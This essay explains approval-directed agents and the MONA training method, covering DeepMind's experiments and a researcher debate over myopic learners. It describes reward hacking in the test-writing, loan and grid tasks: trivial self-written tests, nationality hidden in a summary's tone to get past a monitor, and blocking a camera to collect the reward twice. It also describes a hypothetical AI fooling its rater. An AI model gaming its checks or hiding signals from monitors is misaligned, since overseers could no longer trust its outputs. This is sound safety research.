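Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in 2014. An AI, Arthur, predicts how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano called such systems approval-directed agents and expected their failures to be mild. If Hugh gets bored and rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, and Hugh can see that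 something is wrong. By contrast, an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

The ratings need to show how much better one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating is then

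0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.999

and Arthur takes it.

TAMER, the method for training robots by key press, had used a similar rule since 2009. Among safety researchers, the idea spread partly by word of mouth. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, got it mainly from Christiano and did not offer it as a complete solution. In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned it into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind.

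### How the training rule differs

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering reply. A multi-step hack takes two or more actions that earn the reward only together, such as the gloomy warning followed by the mediocre plan. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this approach fails if each action looks harmless.

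Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, while MONA chooses it to maximise

r₀ + A₀

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and A₀ is the approval, a rater's estimate of how much the action will help later. MONA leaves out every later reward, so the rater has to predict the action's consequences without seeing them. In practice, developers cut each trajectory into one-step episodes before updating the model. Giving a far-sighted learner potential-based bonuses would not have the same effect, because they leave the best policy unchanged, including any tricks it uses to earn reward.

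Standard RLHF for chatbots already has the short learner horizon. What it often lacks is a rater who looks ahead.

### What the models learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two rules on three tasks that the learner could game. Both rules used the same ratings, so they differed only in how far ahead the learner looked.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much they covered. This rating had a tenth of the weight of the score for passing the tests. Suppose the model's code can pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set, and both sets get the top rating. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, writing thorough tests earns a reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and writing trivial ones earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, both earn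 0.1, so training doesn't favor either.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that neither model had seen.

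The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones with the same finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

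The approval signal probably did little in the loan task, because the monitor almost never found anything to penalise. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality in the summary's tone. MONA's advantage here came from preventing the reward for the decision from influencing how the model learned to write the summary.

The third task was a grid with two boxes and a hole. The program was supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. A program that first blocked the camera could push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Programs with a long horizon learned to do this, while those with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in one box. A program that had started out always blocking the camera also stopped doing so after training with MONA. Without approval, programs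 needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

These experiments are good evidence that the learner's horizon matters, but much weaker evidence about raters. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and no people gave ratings. In the grid, the researchers calculated the approval from a program that already behaved perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without the trick.

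Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with learned approval. In the original data from the grid task, ordinary training led to the trick 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two small models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to good behaviour or to the trick. The best program never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and a program that has learned to do so little has little chance to cheat. Longer training could make it more useful or bring the trick back.

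### What the short horizon costs

With perfect approval, MONA would lose nothing, just as a myopic learner with an ideal potential chooses correctly. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert under a more realistic condition, that the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each new situation. MONA can do better because it picks the best next step at every point, whereas the expert may not.

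The loss comes from good moves that raters don't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A rater would have marked it down. In Go, discouraging such moves would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is unreliable, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a trick, and using MONA means giving up both. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they preferred better monitoring. They developed it for later systems whose tricks people might be unable to detect.

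MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. A model can still flatter the user in one reply, or write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for a rater to judge, because a model can carry out an entire scheme within a step that covers a week of work.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, even with small steps. Every step of a harmful plan might happen to look good to the rater, or the model might have learned a harmful aim elsewhere in its training.

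### Is approval any safer than reward?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against short-sighted training in 2020. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA study, defended it in the discussion that followed. Abram Demski, another researcher, partly agreed with both.

Ngo first complained about the burden on raters. An ordinary learner that sends an email can be rewarded later, when a good reply arrives, and training will credit the email. A rater who must approve the email immediately has to guess how the recipient will respond. Shah agreed that this is a handicap, but replied that somebody has to predict distant effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate one action. He did not want to leave that prediction to a model whose idea of a good result might be wrong.

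Ngo also showed that any approval score can be turned into an ordinary reward with the same best behaviour:

reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available at the next step

If an action has an approval of 5 and the best next action has an approval of 4, the corresponding reward with a discount factor of 1 is 5 − 4 = 1. A far-sighted learner trained on these rewards and a myopic learner trained on the approvals would ideally choose the same actions, so a short horizon does not by itself rule out any behaviour.

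Shah answered that far-sighted and myopic learners behave differently when the feedback contains mistakes. Suppose a rater scores one kind of action 0.1 points too high. A far-sighted learner that can repeat the action 100 times gains 10 points from the error, so it would give up something worth almost 10 points to do so. A myopic learner gains only 0.1 points, so it takes the action only if the alternatives are less than 0.1 points better. Ngo replied that a rater who overrates an outcome will also approve too strongly of every action that seems to lead there, and a myopic learner will take those actions one after another.

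Both points seem right, because they concern different errors. A short horizon limits the damage from misjudging a single action, but it gives little protection against a rater who is wrong about what the actions will lead to.

Demski concluded that short-sighted training is a useful idea only if it means that small errors in the feedback can't grow into large errors in the results. In his example, an AI that picks berries could build equipment to fool its rater. The rater wouldn't approve of this, but a far-sighted learner might do it anyway to gain approval later. If developers trained a model one step at a time to copy that learner, the model would build the equipment too, even though its discount factor is 0. Demski did not know how to define the property that matters.

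They also disagreed about what people are good at judging. Shah thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. In a boat-racing game where a program learned to circle for points, he said, a person watching would have disapproved of the circling. Ngo thought people naturally think about outcomes. He argued that a speech is easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and that when a strategy is new, nobody knows what each move is worth. The experiments with the virtual dog and the delivery game favour Shah's view, since people in them tended to judge whether a step was right. But those people could see the best route, so the experiments don't test Ngo's point about new strategies.

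Ngo and Shah did agree that training a model on immediate approval probably won't make its reasoning short-sighted. To predict whether a chess teacher will approve of a move, a model has to think several moves ahead, as the teacher does. A MONA model may therefore be able to plan a trick, and MONA's protection depends on training never having rewarded the model for doing so.

Ngo doubted even that protection. He imagined a model writing a novel one paragraph at a time. To rate the first paragraph, a rater has to picture the rest of the book, and if the rest contains propaganda, picturing it closely enough could sway the rater. A rater who can't picture later steps in that much detail is safe from this, but also can't tell, for example, which bolt a rocket will need months from now. The MONA experiments don't settle the argument, because none of their tasks needed that much foresight.

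### Two horizons, four combinations

The learner and the rater can each have a short or long horizon. In the table, the student preparing for an exam has a chatbot tutor for a whole term.

| Learner's horizon | Rater's horizon | Example | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | The student rates how much she likes each reply, and each rating affects only that reply | The chatbot praises her for rereading the textbook |
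| Long | Short | She gives the same ratings, and training maximises their total over the term | It leaves explanations unfinished so that she keeps coming back |
| Short | Long | A teacher rates how much each reply should help in the exam, and each rating affects only that reply | It gives advice that only looks useful to a teacher, and misses methods the teacher doesn't understand |
| Long | Long | The teacher gives the same ratings, and training maximises their total plus the exam result | It finds a way to raise her grade without teaching her, such as steering her towards an easier exam |

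Giving both the chatbot and the rater a long horizon allows the most improvement, since the chatbot could discover a better way to teach than the teacher knows. It also gives the chatbot the most opportunity to use multi-step tricks. If the rater is short-sighted, lengthening the chatbot's horizon can make things worse, because the chatbot then plans ahead to increase its total reward for the wrong thing.

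Hindsight simulation and MONA both combine a far-sighted rater with a short-sighted learner. They seem to contradict each other because raters are shown consequences in hindsight simulation but have to predict them in MONA. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, the learner's horizon ended with the conversation. Those experiments also addressed a different problem, since a lie about a television is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent.

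The main disagreement is over whether results should affect the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having an unchanging copy of the model read each summary and make the decision. They used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The learner still looked only one step ahead, but it again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy picked up the signal. Ngo had described the same danger for raters who wait until the end and then approve each step separately. If some steps mislead these raters about the result, they will approve those steps too.

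Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, raters ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. But skilled raters may see little difference between good and useless steps, as with strong provers in the maths experiments. The next safest is to predict how useful the action will be if the model continues. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the best choice in many cases. Simulating the results is riskier, and using the real results in full is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

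Whether a developer should show raters a result before they judge the model's work depends on whether the model can influence how that result is measured. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so showing raters that fact exposes a lie without creating a new way to cheat. But a model can change the measurement if it writes its own tests, or if it gives a user a warning that lowers her expectations before she rates a week of dinners. In those cases, it is safer for raters to judge the tests or the warning before they see the resulting score.
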